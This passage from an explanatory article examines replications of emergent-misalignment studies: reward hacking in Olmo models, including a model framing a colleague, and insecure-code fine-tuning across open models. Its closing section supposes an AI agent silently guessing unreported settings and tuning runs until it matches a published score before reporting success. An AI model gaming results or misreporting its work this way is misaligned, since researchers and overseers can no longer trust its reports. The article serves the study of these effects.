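| Judge | Claude Opus 4.6 with one strict rule for all tests |

They replaced the original judges because those often mistook a small model's confusion or gibberish for misalignment. The new judge flags an answer only if it shows clear ill intent, such as deliberate harm or power-seeking. This was probably an improvement, but it means their misalignment rates aren't comparable with Anthropic's.

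All four models learned to cheat under most settings of the KL penalty when the prompt described the loopholes, but only the Olmo models did with the documents alone. Misalignment was much less consistent. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo model's average misalignment rate over six tests was 12.8 per cent with one seed and 10.0 per cent with another. Most of this came from a single test, in which the model framed a colleague in 65 per cent of cases with the first seed and 39 per cent with the second. Without that test, the average for the first seed would be 2.4 per cent.

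The replication also differed from Anthropic's result before reinforcement learning began. Training on the documents alone raised the misalignment scores of the two larger models, but MacDiarmid and colleagues had seen no such increase. In one set of runs, the replicators accidentally combined the documents and the prompt. These runs produced their most extreme examples of misalignment, and they reported the runs separately with an explanation. Without a record of the prompts, other researchers might have compared these runs with the document-only ones.

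This replication supports the general claim that reward hacking can lead to some misalignment outside Anthropic's systems. It gives weaker evidence about the size of the effect, because the models, tasks, documents and judge all changed at once. An effect that still appears after this many changes is probably robust, but if it is weaker or less consistent, nobody can tell which change was responsible.

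Golechha and colleagues released their checkpoints, environments, documents, prompts, hyperparameters and evaluation code. They did not release the training code, because it depends on internal infrastructure, but they wrote a guide for repeating the work with ordinary TRL. They expect this to be easy, but it would not be the same experiment, because their version of TRL ran generation one step ahead of training.

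### Repeating the insecure-code result

Emergent misalignment from insecure code is easier to reproduce because the original researchers published their datasets. It is harder to establish how general the effect is. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that the original headline figure, a misalignment rate of 20 per cent, came from eight questions chosen after the fact for their interesting answers. The rate was 6 per cent on 48 questions that the researchers had registered in advance.

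Schreiber and Goldstein therefore wrote a new test with 240 unfinished sentences for the model to complete and had Claude Haiku 4.5 score the completions from 0 to 10. They trained 12 open models on insecure code and, as a control, on secure code, with two seeds each. The table shows how many points lower the insecure version scored. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Model | First seed | Second seed |
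|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 | 1.00* |

They count only the first two models as consistently misaligned and conclude that the effect is "far from universal". That conclusion depends partly on another reporting rule, under which Qwen3-235B qualifies with a difference of 1.02 points on its first seed and Llama-3.1-70B fails with 0.99. All five models in the table moved in the same direction with both seeds, so "2 of 12" probably understates how many were affected. They list the other seven as showing no effect, but a new test, a new judge and different learning rates might explain some of those null results.

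Other groups have also found that large models are susceptible. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports lower alignment after insecure-code training in all four large model families it covers, including GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B. It used the original eight questions, so its agreement with Schreiber and Goldstein on these two models does not depend on one set of prompts.

Claims about how the effect behaves are less secure. The experiments in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also produced misalignment, and at first a few good examples seemed to remove it almost immediately. This rapid recovery came largely from differences in response length between the datasets. After the researchers evened out the lengths without changing the meaning, the models could become misaligned and recover repeatedly. A reader could check for this by comparing response lengths in the released training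 data.

### Replication by AI agents

AI systems already take part in this work. Golechha and colleagues say they relied heavily on Claude, and they put their replication guide in `CLAUDE.md`, a file that Anthropic's coding agent reads as instructions. This shows that researchers expect agents to rerun their experiments, but not how often an agent succeeds on its own. Claude's help with one replication is also weak evidence about others.

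An agent could greatly reduce the labour of replication, much of which is installing old packages, matching settings and restarting failed jobs. It could also hide the problems that a replication should expose. If a paper omits the learning-rate schedule, an agent may pick a plausible one and never mention it in the final report. The agent should therefore log every value it had to guess, so that the original researchers can see what they left out.

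An agent that knows the published score can keep changing settings until it gets close, then report a successful replication. If noise gives each attempt a 20 per cent chance of falling within the accepted range, ten independent attempts have an 89 per cent chance of at least one match. Researchers can prevent this by withholding the score until the agent has fixed its configuration and reporting rule, and by publishing all its attempts.
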